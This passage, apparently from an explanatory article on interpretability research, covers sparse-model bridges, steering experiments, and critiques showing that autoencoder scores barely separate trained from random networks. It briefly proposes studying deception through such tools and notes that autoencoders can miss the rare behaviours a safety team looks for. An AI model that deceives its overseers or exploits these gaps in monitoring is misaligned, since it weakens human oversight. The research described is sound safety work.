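A bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back again. It is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the channels of the sparse model. The connections between these features are also sparse enough to read, which addresses the main weakness of ordinary sparse autoencoders. To keep the two models consistent, training sometimes starts a calculation in one model, converts the activations with a bridge and finishes the calculation in the other. The result should match the dense model's prediction.

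Gao and colleagues tested this by steering a four-layer dense model in two tasks. In each task, they found a channel in the sparse model that seemed to represent something relevant, changed it, and used the bridge to transfer the change to the dense model.

- **Closing a quotation.** The text contained a string that opened with a double quote. The researchers set the channel for the type of quote to the value it would have had for a single quote. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote.
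- **Ending a line of code.** After `return True` the next token should be a new line, while after `while True` it should be a colon. The researchers set a channel to its value for `while True`, and the dense model became more likely to write a colon after `return True`. The effect was weaker than in the first task.

The results suggest that a readable channel in one model corresponds to something the other model uses. They don't show that the two models process it the same way, since steering needs only a shared representation at one point. The researchers also chose both channels by hand and call the work preliminary.

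Bridges don't avoid the computation needed for sparse training either, because someone still has to train the sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing it by training a bridged model only on text related to one important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This model would explain less of the dense model, but it might be enough for a safety argument about that behaviour.

### Would a random network score as well?

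Researchers usually score features by how well a language model can describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict whether marked tokens in new passages would activate those features.

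In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in small models, which fits an earlier finding that these scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. When Heap and colleagues fed the model fresh noise instead of a consistent list of numbers for each token, the scores fell almost to chance.

The noise result suggests an explanation. A random network still receives the same input every time the word "cat" appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "cat" even though the network has learned nothing about cats. In the random networks, most features in every layer responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. So autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, as Heap and colleagues say,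 but the usual score doesn't measure it.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In a second, the directions could change but had to stay fairly close to their random starting points. In a third, the encoder was random, which determined in advance what each feature would respond to.

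The best scores from these baselines were close to those of fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a known concept with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan.

However, the second version is less random than it sounds. Its directions could keep an overlap of 0.8 with their starting points and still have an overlap of 0.6 with a direction that training found useful. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, so this version could still learn a lot. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and the copy explained 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained autoencoder. The concept test fails most clearly, because in one comparison the fixed random directions matched the trained ones at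 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, one is likely to track almost any concept.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data whose true features were known. They mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones. An autoencoder could therefore score well on average and still miss a rare behaviour that a safety team was looking for. The fourth kind recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the failure isn't inevitable.

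Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders. That criticism also applies to claims that a new training method has made a model more legible. For example, the ParityTransformer of Mack and colleagues, which limits how many features are active, beat two kinds of autoencoder on the concept test by 0.016 and 0.033. Those leads are about as large as the 0.03 gap between trained autoencoders and the restricted ones, so they are weak evidence of greater legibility. A score is more informative when researchers also report the score of a random version. Cao and colleagues did this for their edits to Qwen-3-8B. Removing the parts most closely tied to a feature was 6.7 times as precise as removing random parts. With VPD's parts, targeted removal was only 0.9 times as precise as random removal.

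### What frontier laboratories have published

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published work on their own large models explains ordinary networks after training. In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues describe a 2025 project that used transcoders to trace circuits in production models. That project didn't fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, and the connections between features were so noisy that researchers had to work out a separate circuit for each prompt. These are research projects, so they don't show how much either company relies on such tools when deciding whether to release a model.

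Gao and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, don't expect their method to make interpreting a whole frontier model feasible either. They propose building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and studying the circuits in them. If large dense models use similar circuits, researchers would know what to look for in them.
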